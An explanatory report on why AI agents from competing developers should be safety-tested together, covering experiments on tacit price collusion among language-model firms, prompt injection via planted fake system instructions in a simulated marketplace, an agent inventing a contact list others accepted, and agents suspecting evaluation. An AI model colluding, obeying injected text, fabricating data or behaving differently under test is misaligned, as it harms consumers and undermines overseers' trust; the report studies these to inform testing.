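# Coordinating safety tests of interacting AI agents across competing developers

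## Why one developer cannot test its agents against everyone else's

Joint safety testing of AI agents means running agents from competing companies together, preferably before release, to find failures caused by their interactions. This is still rare. Companies that build advanced AI test their own systems at length, and some have tested a rival's, but they mostly test one system at a time. Meanwhile, agents from different companies have begun to interact in ordinary commerce.

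An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) combined with software that lets it work through a task in several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out through a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, and the result goes back to the model, which then plans the next step. What an agent does at each step therefore depends on the results of earlier steps. When it interacts with another agent, much of what it gets back depends on what that other agent does.

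A developer is a company that trains a model and builds agents on it, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. A deployer is an organisation that puts an agent to use, such as a bank with an automated help desk, whether or not it built the agent. Many firms that sell or run agents don't train their own models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The developer of a model may never have seen the instructions and tools that a deployer adds.

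Pre-deployment testing means testing a model or agent before releasing it for general use, while the developer can still change it or hold it back.

### A purchase between two agents

Suppose someone asks an agent from company A to buy a washing machine, and the shop uses an agent from company B to quote prices and take orders. For both the buyer and the shop, the other party's agent is the counterparty agent, meaning the one their own agent interacts with.

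Most of the parts for this already exist. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an agent pay for a purchase after the user has confirmed it, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026). Albu (2026) reported in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* that Walmart was placing its shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. In October Walmart also admitted outside shopping agents to its websites and marketplace, under terms of service described in MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026). But Amazon blocks such agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

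Companies A and B could check each other's work in two different ways. In cross-testing, A runs its own tests on B's model, which might check whether the model lies about stock or gives in to a customer who pleads for a forbidden discount. B can do the same to A's model, and each company gets a report on a single model. In a joint interaction test, the testers put both agents in the same mock shop, give each its own task, and measure what happens between them.

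Reid and colleagues describe a failure that shows the difference, in which two agents use the same word with different meanings. Suppose the order form has a field labelled "authorised". The buyer's agent fills it in to record that the customer approves of the price. The shop's agent reads it as a final order and ships the machine. Each agent has behaved correctly given its own understanding of the word, and both could pass every test that A and B run on them separately.

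Separate testing is still useful here. Reid and colleagues also imagine a procurement agent with permission to spend $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation lasts for days, and the company lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. Its developer could have found that flaw alone, with a scripted seller and a tester who thought to change the limit mid-negotiation. The failures a developer cannot find alone are those that depend on how a particular other agent behaves.

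Reid and colleagues consulted Australian and other industry practitioners and found that, as of mid-2026, few organisations deliberately connected agents to one another. In some of the most advanced cases they cite, such as automated supplier negotiations for Walmart, the other party was still human. The autumn's shopping products suggest that this is changing, at least in retail.

### The problem as Hammond and colleagues put it

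*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the usual reference for the problem. Its authors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It sorts the failures of interacting agents into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as when competing sellers' agents keep prices high).

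They argue against relying on single-agent tests partly because agents that faithfully serve their own users can still produce a terrible result together, even when those users want nearly the same things. This claim leaves open how often that happens. Their argument about safeguards is more concrete. A model that refuses to carry out a cyberattack may still perform one harmless-looking step of it while other models perform the rest, so a model's good behavior when tested alone is weak evidence that the group is safe. Small errors may also be tolerable in one agent but compound across many.

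All this suggests testing agents together, but Hammond and colleagues see three difficulties. First, multi-agent tests share the known weaknesses of single-system tests, including the gap between a test and real use. Second, researchers are still working out which chains of events a multi-agent test should look for. Third, developers may have to coordinate their safety testing because their agents could meet in the real world, but "concerns about commercial sensitivity could be a barrier". Hammond and colleagues add that governments could help developers coordinate, for instance through AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) and the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading developers fund.

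That passage is only a few sentences long, with nearly every verb hedged, and it does not specify which information is too sensitive to share or what a government would do. But Hammond and colleagues do give a reason to doubt that the problem will solve itself. They write that many multi-agent risks have the structure of collective action problems, in which each party gains if everyone contributes and gains still more if the others do the work. They expect private companies to do too little about such risks unless the companies agree on common protocols.

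### Three tiers of governance and the joint evaluation gap

Eighteen months later, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, took up the question for the country's industry department. Their framework sorts deployments by how much shared governance applies to any two agents that interact.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent in the system, as when an insurer's agents pass claims to one another. The organisation knows where each agent came from and can change or stop any of them. It can also assemble and test the whole system in a sandbox (a closed copy of the working environment). This is difficult and expensive, but no outsider has to agree to it.

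In federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The participants may write the rules together, or one party may set them for everyone, as a marketplace does and as Walmart appears to do in its terms for outside agents. Each organisation controls its own agents and relies on the framework to trust the rest. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes smoothly between two national regulators because an international body has set common rules.

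In open environments, agents interact without a central authority or shared agreement, as when a shopping agent visits a website unannounced and without accepting any terms. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every counterparty in such a setting as possibly hostile, however cooperative it first appears.

The joint evaluation gap begins at the second tier. Reid and colleagues use the term for the situation in which no single participant can evaluate the combined system of several parties' agents. It occurs when the behaviour that matters arises only when the agents act together, and each organisation can observe only its own part of the system. An organisation cannot inspect the design, settings or running state of the other parties' agents, and its logs cover only its own side of the exchange.

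Reid and colleagues would prefer the shared agreement to require joint testing, in a shared environment that approximates real use and returns results to all participants. Where no such environment exists, an organisation can test against imitation counterparties, such as further copies of its own agent. They concede that this is less valid than testing with the real counterparties, and the "authorised" mix-up shows one reason. Two copies of the same agent are likely to read the word in the same way, so the test would probably pass.

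Reid and colleagues write for deployers, so applying their work to developers takes some care. A marketplace can make joint testing a condition of entry, and a deployer that wants the business will comply. Two developers with unreleased models share no marketplace, and no agreement obliges either to take part in joint tests. Before release, their position is in one respect worse than in the federated tier, because they face the joint evaluation gap without the framework that might close it. Their position is worse still in open environments, where nobody can list in advance the agents that ought to take part.

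### Counting the combinations

Even if every developer were willing to cooperate, there would be many combinations of agents to test. Six developers with three agents each would have 18 agents, which could form 153 pairs (18 × 17 ÷ 2). Only 18 of those pairs, three per developer, would be between agents from the same developer, and the other 135 would be between agents from different developers. The agents could also form 816 groups of three, and only six of those groups, one per developer, would come from a single company.

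| Agents in the group | All groups | Inside one company | Across companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 153 | 18 | 135 |
| 3 | 816 | 6 | 810 |
| 4 | 3,060 | 0 | 3,060 |

Forty-eight pairs include at least one of a given developer's agents, and the developer can test three of those pairs without anyone else's product.

Tests also have to be repeated when a developer replaces an agent with a new version. That agent's pairings with the other 17 need testing again, and 15 of those are with other companies' agents. If each of the 18 agents were replaced every three months, there would be 72 replacements a year and 1,080 cross-company pairings to retest.

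Testing each pair once is also not enough. Agents' behaviour is partly random, and Reid and colleagues point out that the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, so testers need repeated runs. If a pair fails once in every hundred runs on average, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is 0.99 to the power n, which is still 37 per cent after a hundred runs and falls to about 5 per cent only after three hundred. Three hundred runs for each of the 135 pairs is 40,500 runs, and that covers only one scenario, without swapping the roles of buyer and seller. Three hundred runs for each of the 810 groups of three is 243,000. Real markets will contain far more than 18 agents, and deployers' instructions will multiply the variants, so a complete test is not feasible.

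Testing every combination would also be wasteful, because many will hardly ever occur and others will occur with little at stake. An agent that books freight, for example, will rarely interact with one that tutors schoolchildren. Reid and colleagues weigh each failure by how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Developers can use the same reasoning to prioritize pairs that interact often and pairs that can move money or take irreversible actions.

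The concentration that Staufer and colleagues found also helps. If nearly all agents run on three families of models, testing a modest number of pairings between families may reveal many of the problems that arise between agents. These tests could still miss some, because two agents on the same model can differ a good deal in their instructions and tools.

Some failures arise from many agents acting together rather than from any particular pair. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which one seller cuts its price, a large population of customers' agents switches to it at once, the seller raises its price in response, and the whole population moves on to the next cheapest. To find this failure, testers need many agents but hardly need to include every possible pair. They would do better to start with a few agents and a narrow set of actions, then enlarge the test as they come to understand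 it, as Reid and colleagues recommend for systems inside one organisation. With any such selection, a rare failure in an untested combination will stay hidden until those agents interact in use.

### What buying a rival's product leaves out

A developer can, however, do some of this testing alone. Rivals sell their agents to the public, so it can buy access and run its own unreleased agent against them in its own sandbox, without making an agreement with rivals or handing its model to anyone. This does test how the agents interact, and because few model families are in wide use, it could cover much of what a new agent will meet in its first weeks. A developer that has not run these tests cannot fairly blame its competitors' secrecy for the gaps in its testing.

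But a developer can buy only what is already on sale. If A and B both plan to release new agents next month, each can test its new agent only against the other's old one, and the two new agents will first interact when customers are using them. Public documentation does not help, either. Staufer and colleagues' index covers only publicly available products and excludes internal systems and limited pre-releases.

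Another obstacle is that deployers keep some of their agents' instructions private. These written instructions set an agent's goals and limits, and a shop has good reason to hide some of them, such as the lowest price its agent may accept. Company A can buy access to the model the shop uses, but it cannot reproduce the shop's agent without the instructions. If it guesses at them, its test has the same weakness as any test against an imitation counterparty. Even when A can reach the shop's agent itself, it sees only the agent's messages, so it may learn that a deal went wrong without learning why. Public information does little to fill these gaps. In their index of 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than just the underlying model.

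Test results can also go out of date. A rival can change its model, or a deployer its instructions, the day after the test. Even if every agent stays the same, the surroundings change. Reid and colleagues give the example of a reservation agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, it may be competing for the same scarce slots with dozens of agents from many providers, and against strategies that nobody was using during the test.

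## What experiments with agents from different developers have shown

Researchers can already buy access to models from several companies and have agents built on them interact. Their experiments bear on whether interacting agents fail in ways that a test of one agent would miss, and whether it matters if the agents come from different companies. Answering the second question requires comparing mixed groups with groups that all run on one model. If the single-model groups fail as often as the mixed ones, a developer can find the problem by testing copies of its own agent together, without involving its rivals.

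Few studies make that comparison. Two experiments from 2026 do, both with sellers in a simplified market. It is missing from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated shopping market, and from the AI Village, an open-ended project run by the organisation Sage.

### Differing goals and differing conventions

Some failures occur only when agents have different goals. Sellers' agents that each pursue their own profit may settle on high prices without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. A seller's agent may deceive a buyer's agent to close a sale. Agents that share a fishery may deplete it, because each gains by taking more and bears only part of the loss.

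Other failures can happen simply because agents follow different conventions. In the hypothetical washing machine sale, which is based on a failure that Reid and colleagues describe, nobody wants the wrong result. Suppose company A's agents always read "authorised" as approval of the price, and company B's always read it as a final order. Either company's agent can play either role, so there are four possible tests.

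| Buyer's agent | Shop's agent | What follows once the buyer's agent fills in "authorised" |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | The shop waits for a separate order, as the buyer's agent expects |
| B | B | The customer has already decided to buy, and the shop ships |
| A | B | The shop ships a machine that the customer never ordered |
| B | A | The shop waits for an order that never comes |

The agents pass both same-company tests but fail both mixed tests. The two failures differ, so a tester who tried only one assignment of roles would find the unsanctioned purchase or the missing delivery, but not both. If each agent always interprets the word the same way, a single run will expose the problem, and the two companies can fix it by writing down what the field means.

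Agents can sometimes repair a mismatch themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent, Doug, that had learned to download research papers and tried to teach the skill to another agent, Mira, whose system had a different setup. The two noticed the difference, Doug explained its configuration, and they found a method that worked. But missing software usually produces an error message, whereas a misread "authorised" field produces what looks like a successful sale, so neither agent would have a reason to stop and check how the other had read the field.

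### Four companies' models in one market

The most direct evidence on mixing agents from different developers comes from a pricing game. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put language models in charge of four competing firms, each selling one product that cost 1.00 to make. The agents set their prices simultaneously in each period. Simulated customers then divided their purchases among the four products or bought nothing, and cheaper products sold more. Lee told each agent to maximise its long-run profit and showed it every firm's prices, along with its own sales and profits, for the last 20 periods. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention coordination.

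The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium price of 1.33. At that price, each of the four firms earns about 0.08 per period, and none can gain by changing its price alone. The monopoly benchmark is 2.05, the price the firms would charge if they acted as a single monopolist, and each would earn 0.20. Each firm would then have an incentive to undercut the others, because a firm that drops to 1.50 while the rest stay at 2.05 raises its own profit to 0.34 and reduces each rival's to 0.08.

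Lee's collusion index locates the firms' average profit between the benchmarks:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means full monopoly profit. The index also falls when prices climb so far above 2.05 that customers stop buying, so a low value does not always mean the firms are competing.

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model) and set reasoning to the lowest available level. Lee tested 11 markets: four with a single model, six with two firms on each of two models, covering every pair, and one with all four models. Each market ran 20 times for 200 periods, and the results come from the last 50 periods of each run. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods.

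| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
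| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The index averages 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model markets, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Each model fills a quarter of the places in both groups, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The market with all four models colluded less than the single-model average, but after a correction for testing seven mixtures at once, the difference is significant in only one of Lee's two statistical tests. By the same test, Gemini and Claude together colluded significantly more than they did in their single-model markets. The differences for the other five mixtures are not significant in either test after the correction.

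Taken alone, the overall averages would weaken the case for joint testing. Four copies of Claude reached near-monopoly profits in 17 of 20 runs, so Anthropic could find Claude's tendency to collude without help from rivals.

But an average over mixed markets doesn't show a developer how its own agent will behave alongside a particular competitor's. Four copies of DeepSeek produce an index of 0.24, and half of their runs end near the competitive level. When two DeepSeek firms share the market with two firms run by Google's Gemini, the market's index is 0.73, and the DeepSeek firms' own index is 0.87. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two markets, 0.03 to 0.45 and 0.59 to 0.85, do not overlap. If DeepSeek's developer had tested only copies of its own agent, it would have concluded that the agent colludes only moderately, which is wrong for a market shared with Gemini.

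The same pattern is clearer in market stability. Markets with only Gemini firms settled in 19 of 20 runs, but when two of the four firms ran on GPT, only one run in 20 settled. Google would have seen no sign of trouble from testing copies of Gemini, whereas OpenAI could have found the cause by testing GPT alone, since no GPT-only run settled.

Lee attributes much of this to each model's pricing habits. In every run, every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude nearly stopped adjusting, even when a rival undercut them. When Gemini is present, prices start and end higher. If this explanation is right, a developer could measure some of the relevant habits on its own by recording its agent's opening price and its response to scripted undercutting. However, Lee developed the explanation after seeing the results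 from mixed markets and did not use the habits to predict how a new mix of models would behave. Until someone does, single-agent measurements are a promising way to choose which pairs of agents to test, but a poor substitute for testing them.

Gemini raised prices and DeepSeek followed, but Gemini profited less. In their shared market, Gemini's firms charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek's 1.79, and that six-cent difference shifted a good deal of the profit to DeepSeek. A company that examined only its own agent's earnings would be misled about which model had pushed the price up.

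### A market that two firms divide

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) also found little average effect from mixing agents from different developers, using a different market game. In this game, agents for two firms choose how much of each of two products to make. The firms can collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other.

The researchers measured how far each firm specialised and how concentrated the sales of each product became, relative to the competitive equilibrium. They combined the two measures into a score from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs without any rule against collusion.

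The same-model pairs averaged 2.98 and the mixed pairs 3.22. Scores had a standard deviation of about 1.06 from run to run, so a gap of 0.24 with 45 runs in each group is weak evidence that mixing models makes collusion worse. It is better evidence that using different companies' models does not reliably prevent collusion. The highest average, 3.60, came from pairing GPT-5 Mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 2.93 and 2.80 when each was paired with itself.

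Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested remedies. A written prohibition in each agent's instructions barely lowered the overall average score, from 3.10 to 3.02, and with two GPT-5 Mini agents the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. An outside system that monitored the market and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions lowered the average to 1.82. A developer can add a prohibition to its own agent's instructions, but it normally lacks the authority over the market needed to fine someone else's agent.

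### The settings that deployers choose

Differences in agents' goals and data may matter more than which company developed them. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their main pricing experiments with agents based on a single open model, DeepSeek-R1, so the results don't compare developers. They instead varied choices that a deployer would make. Two agents instructed to maximise long-run profit set prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 per cent when one of the two had a short-term goal instead, and to 7 per cent when one had poorer data on its competitor's past prices. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one left the figure almost unchanged, at 21 per cent.

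Agents from two shops that use the same model but configure it differently could behave less alike than agents from two shops that use rival developers' models and configure them the same way. A joint test between developers would miss this variation if it used one standard set of instructions.

The number of agents also matters. In the same experiments, three sellers' agents raised prices by 36 per cent, four by 11 per cent and five by 3 per cent. Testing only three agents would therefore have suggested a much more serious problem than testing only five. These figures don't establish a general rule about group size, since Lee's four Claude firms priced about 43 per cent above the competitive level. The two experiments differ in model, instructions and market, any of which could explain the gap.

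### Buyers, sellers and deception

More can go wrong in a shopping market, because the agents search, talk, make offers and pay. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated one in *Magentic Marketplace*, with up to 100 agents for customers and 300 for businesses that sold either restaurant meals or home repairs. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with open models, and ran each experiment five times. Their main measure was consumer welfare, which for each purchase is the value of the customer's request minus the price. The value counts only if the seller meets the whole request.

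They reported results model by model and did not compare mixed markets with single-model ones, so their clearest finding concerns interaction in general. When three identical businesses appeared in a list of search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. When businesses sent proposals one after another, the models that completed purchases took the first proposal in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never the third. A test that shows an agent three offers side by side would therefore miss its tendency to favour the fastest seller in a live market.

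The failure depends on interaction, so a static test of one agent misses it. But reproducing it doesn't require coordination between developers, because one developer could use three scripted sellers that reply at different times.

The experiments on deception have the same limit. Bansal and colleagues wrote false claims into some businesses' descriptions, such as invented awards and warnings of food poisoning at competitors. In others they planted text, disguised as system instructions, that told the buyer's agent which business to choose. GPT-4o was very vulnerable to the planted instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. The companies' products differed greatly, but the researchers had fixed the deceptive text in advance. Deceptive bargaining between two companies' agents would be harder to anticipate, because a seller's agent could change its story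 in response to what the buyer's agent said.

### Shared work and shared resources

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes the AI Village, where Sage gave each agent its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat. Between April and December 2025, the project assigned 16 goals, from raising money for charity to running a chess tournament, to a changing group of 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek.

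While the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents accepted that the list existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. The error spread because the other agents agreed too readily, not because the agents had conflicting goals or understood the words differently. A test of o3 alone could reveal its tendency to invent data. To see whether Claude or Gemini would believe the invention, a tester has to expose them to it, though a scripted agent with a false list might be enough in place of o3.

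The Village can't show whether mixing models from different companies made things worse, because there was only one run, with one continuing copy of each model and no parallel village of o3 copies for comparison. Tekofsky calls the episodes existence proofs and warns against treating them as controlled measurements. Contact between agents also sometimes helped. In a competition to win as many games as possible, agents that copied others' choices of game scored higher than they would have alone.

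Agents from a single company can also act together in ways that matter for safety. OpenAI's agents were cooperating with one another before the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because these agents all came from OpenAI, the incident is not evidence about how agents from different developers interact.

The evidence on shared resources is thinner still. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, groups of five agents share a fishery, a pasture or an environment they can pollute. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that the agents meet each month to discuss how to use the resource. Most groups fail to preserve it, according to the summary of GovSim in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). These are failures of interaction, but they don't by themselves show that it matters whether the agents come from different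 developers.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) is better suited to the question because its design includes mixed populations of models. Six players start with 40 units each and may put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a set probability. The players can reach the target by giving 20 each. If one gives nothing, the other five have to give 24 each to reach it, and the one who gave nothing keeps all 40. An agent that contributes the same amount whatever the others do may look cooperative when it plays with copies of itself. In a less generous group, it may let the group miss the target or let the others benefit from its contributions while giving less themselves. Experiments with fixed partners can show whether an agent behaves this way or responds to the group.

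### From released models to unreleased agents

Simulations with released models can show that a failure is possible and suggest how it happens, but their numbers go out of date quickly. Lee used the cheapest models, one set of instructions and one market, and does not expect the ranking of the models to last. In the Village, GPT-5.2 had not shown the behavior that made o3 disruptive earlier in the year. A new version can also introduce behavior that its predecessor lacked, and Lee's results on stability suggest that changing some of the participants can destabilize a whole market.

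The test environments remain useful for longer than the results. Microsoft has published the code for its marketplace, and Lee collected all 220 runs in two sessions of about three hours each. A developer could test an unreleased agent alongside rivals' current models in either kind of market, using copies of its own agent as the comparison group. It would still lack access to rivals' unreleased models.

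These simulations also differ from real use in ways that more runs will not fix. Lee's agents could not talk to each other, and the agents in Microsoft's market did not learn from earlier purchases. Deployed agents may do both, under private instructions that the testers have not seen. Agents may also behave differently when they assume they are being tested. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025 the Village's agents more often assumed they were in training or under evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro described its situation as a simulation, even though the project was sending real emails to people.

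The experiments provide the least evidence about mismatched conventions. Lee gave all four models the same instructions and reply format, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also prescribed the form of each answer. This makes prices and quantities easy to compare, but it gives two agents little opportunity to interpret a field differently. Both experiments measured collusion, which also appeared among copies of a single model, so a developer can find much of it alone. Neither experiment could have found the unsanctioned purchase, which also passes every same-company test.

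## Why developers may stay out of a shared test that would benefit them all

Two companies have to put their agents into the same test to find the unsanctioned purchase before customers do. Either may decline even if both would gain, because a company that takes part spends resources whether or not the other joins. A small game with illustrative numbers shows how this can happen.

### A test that needs everyone

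Suppose a host invites several developers to a joint interaction test, which can go ahead only if all of them join. If it goes ahead, each developer gains b, the value of finding and fixing failures before release. Each developer that joins also loses c because of what it reveals to competitors. It loses c even if the test falls through, because it has to disclose some things early, such as when its next agent will be ready. A developer that stays out neither gains nor loses anything.

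With b = 10 and c = 4, each of two developers faces these payoffs:

| | The other joins | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Join | 6 | −4 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a developer loses c = 4 by joining and gains b = 10 if the other developer also joins. If p is the chance that the other joins, joining yields 10p − 4 on average, so it is worthwhile when p is at least 0.4, or c/b in general. A neutral host that keeps each company's information from the other might cut c to 1, and then a 10 per cent chance is enough.

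With six developers, each depends on the other five. If they decide independently and each joins with probability q, all five others join with probability q⁵. Joining is worthwhile when q⁵ is at least 0.4, so each of the others must be about 83 per cent likely to join. At 80 per cent, all five join only a third of the time, and a developer that joins loses 0.7 on average. The neutral host lowers the requirement only to 63 per cent. An organiser might therefore do better to start with pairs of developers, even though pairs will miss failures that require agents from three companies.

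Game theorists call this an assurance problem. If everyone else has joined, a developer gains 6 by staying in and nothing by backing out. If nobody else has joined, a developer that joins loses 4. Full participation and no participation are therefore both stable, and a group can remain stuck with no participation even though every member prefers full participation. Nobody has to pay the developers to join, but each needs good reason to believe that the others will.

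A host can provide some of that confidence by asking each developer for a private promise to join if all the others do, and disclosing nothing until it holds every promise. Signing then carries little risk, because most of the exposure comes only once the test is going ahead. The remaining risk is that a developer signs, waits for the others to open up, and then withdraws.

### What research on AI races adds

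Analyses of this kind usually start from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). The paper is about how much each company invests in safety, including its willingness to delay a release, rather than about joint tests. Suppose one company cuts that investment to develop faster. Its rivals now expect to finish lower in the race, which gives them a reason to cut their own. If they all do so, they end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products.

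Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. Their definition is fairly loose, requiring only that each party does better by holding back given what it expects the others to do. Under a stricter definition, each party does better by holding back no matter what the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The joint test meets only the looser definition, because holding back makes sense only for a developer that doubts the others will take part.

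"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five factors that favour cooperation: more trust, a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting others' cooperation, and a larger shared loss when nobody cooperates. A developer that stays out of the joint test gains nothing from the others' cooperation, because the test cannot run without that developer. This makes the joint test an easier problem than the development race the paper analyses. The paper also presents its analysis as a pessimistic scenario, since it assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which it concedes may not be true of AI.

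Later work disputes how well the prisoner's dilemma describes AI races. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance problem, because the danger is so great that each state would rather cooperate as long as the other does.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that whether companies race or hold back depends on the risk of disaster. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behaviour that neither firm would want to depart from alone. At intermediate levels, racing and mutual restraint are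 both equilibria, much like the two stable outcomes of the joint test. When the risk is high, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

Fear of a shared disaster is unlikely to make developers cooperate on tests for ordinary failures between agents, such as a wrongly shipped washing machine, because these don't threaten to wipe out both companies' profits. Some joint failures could be far worse, but developers may need joint tests to learn which ones. They could therefore underestimate a risk and skip the tests that would have revealed it.

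*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to a rival. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but raised their own chance of a setback at the end. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game with language models as players, lists the payoffs for each round. An unsafe player earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe player earned 1.0 and 0.6 respectively.

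Fernández Domingos and Han had expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The most reliable predictor was the rival's previous move. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after the rival had done so. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned hypotheses had failed, and their participants were not running companies. Still, the results suggest that a host might recruit more developers by showing that rivals have signed up than by stressing the danger.

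Developers' policies also depend on what rivals do. Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It replaced that policy in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as the company's main justification for the change. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it will do only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly.

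These policies are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company that wanted to move faster for its own reasons could give the same explanation. But they show that at least two leading developers are willing to make conditional promises, and a promise to join a test if the others join is a much smaller commitment than a promise to pause.

### Reading the results without taking part

The game changes if the host publishes its findings and can run the test with five developers instead of six. A developer that stays out can read that several companies' agents misinterpret the "authorised" field, then check its own agent in private. Suppose this is worth 7. The developer misses the other 3 units of benefit because nobody has tested its agent with the others, but it avoids the exposure cost of 4. Joining is worth 6, so a developer that expects the other five to go ahead prefers to stay out.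 If two developers reason this way, only four remain and the test does not run.

More trust can now make things worse. Askell and colleagues note that in some games, greater confidence in the other party weakens the incentive to cooperate, and this has become such a game. If participants still gain the full 10 when one developer is missing, the two choices compare as follows:

value of joining = 10 × (chance that at least four of the other five join) − 4

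value of staying out = 7 × (chance that all five join)

A developer does better to join only when each of the others is between about 69 and 97 per cent likely to join. Below that range, the test is too likely to fall through. Above it, the test is so likely to go ahead without the developer that it does better to wait for the results.

The host could again require all six to take part, which would leave a free-rider with nothing to read but raise the required confidence back to 83 per cent. It could instead reduce exposure. If c falls below 3, joining is worth more than 7 and a developer no longer does better by free-riding. The host could also keep the most useful details, such as full records of the agents' exchanges, for participants. That would strengthen the incentive to join but also withhold safety information from outside researchers and from developers that could not afford to take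 part.

Developers have more reason to join tests for failures that depend on which agents are paired than tests for common misunderstandings. Once somebody has written down what "authorised" means, every developer can use the definition, including those that stayed out of the test. But in Lee's pricing experiment, DeepSeek's agents colluded far more alongside Gemini than among themselves, and a developer whose agent was missing from such a test would learn little about its own agent.

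Someone also has to pay to build the test. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because they pay large fixed costs upfront while much of the benefit goes to others. A shared testing environment has the same problem. One remedy the paper discusses is a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers, that would fund joint safety research. If the law required developers to buy this insurance, they would all have to help pay for the research.

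### Release dates that do not coincide

Developers that want to test unreleased agents together must have them ready at the same time. Suppose that six developers each release a model every 13 weeks and have a nearly finished version available for the four weeks before release, and that a joint test takes two weeks. If the release dates fall at random, any two developers have a 31 per cent chance of overlapping for long enough to run the test. For all six, the chance is about one in 1,900.

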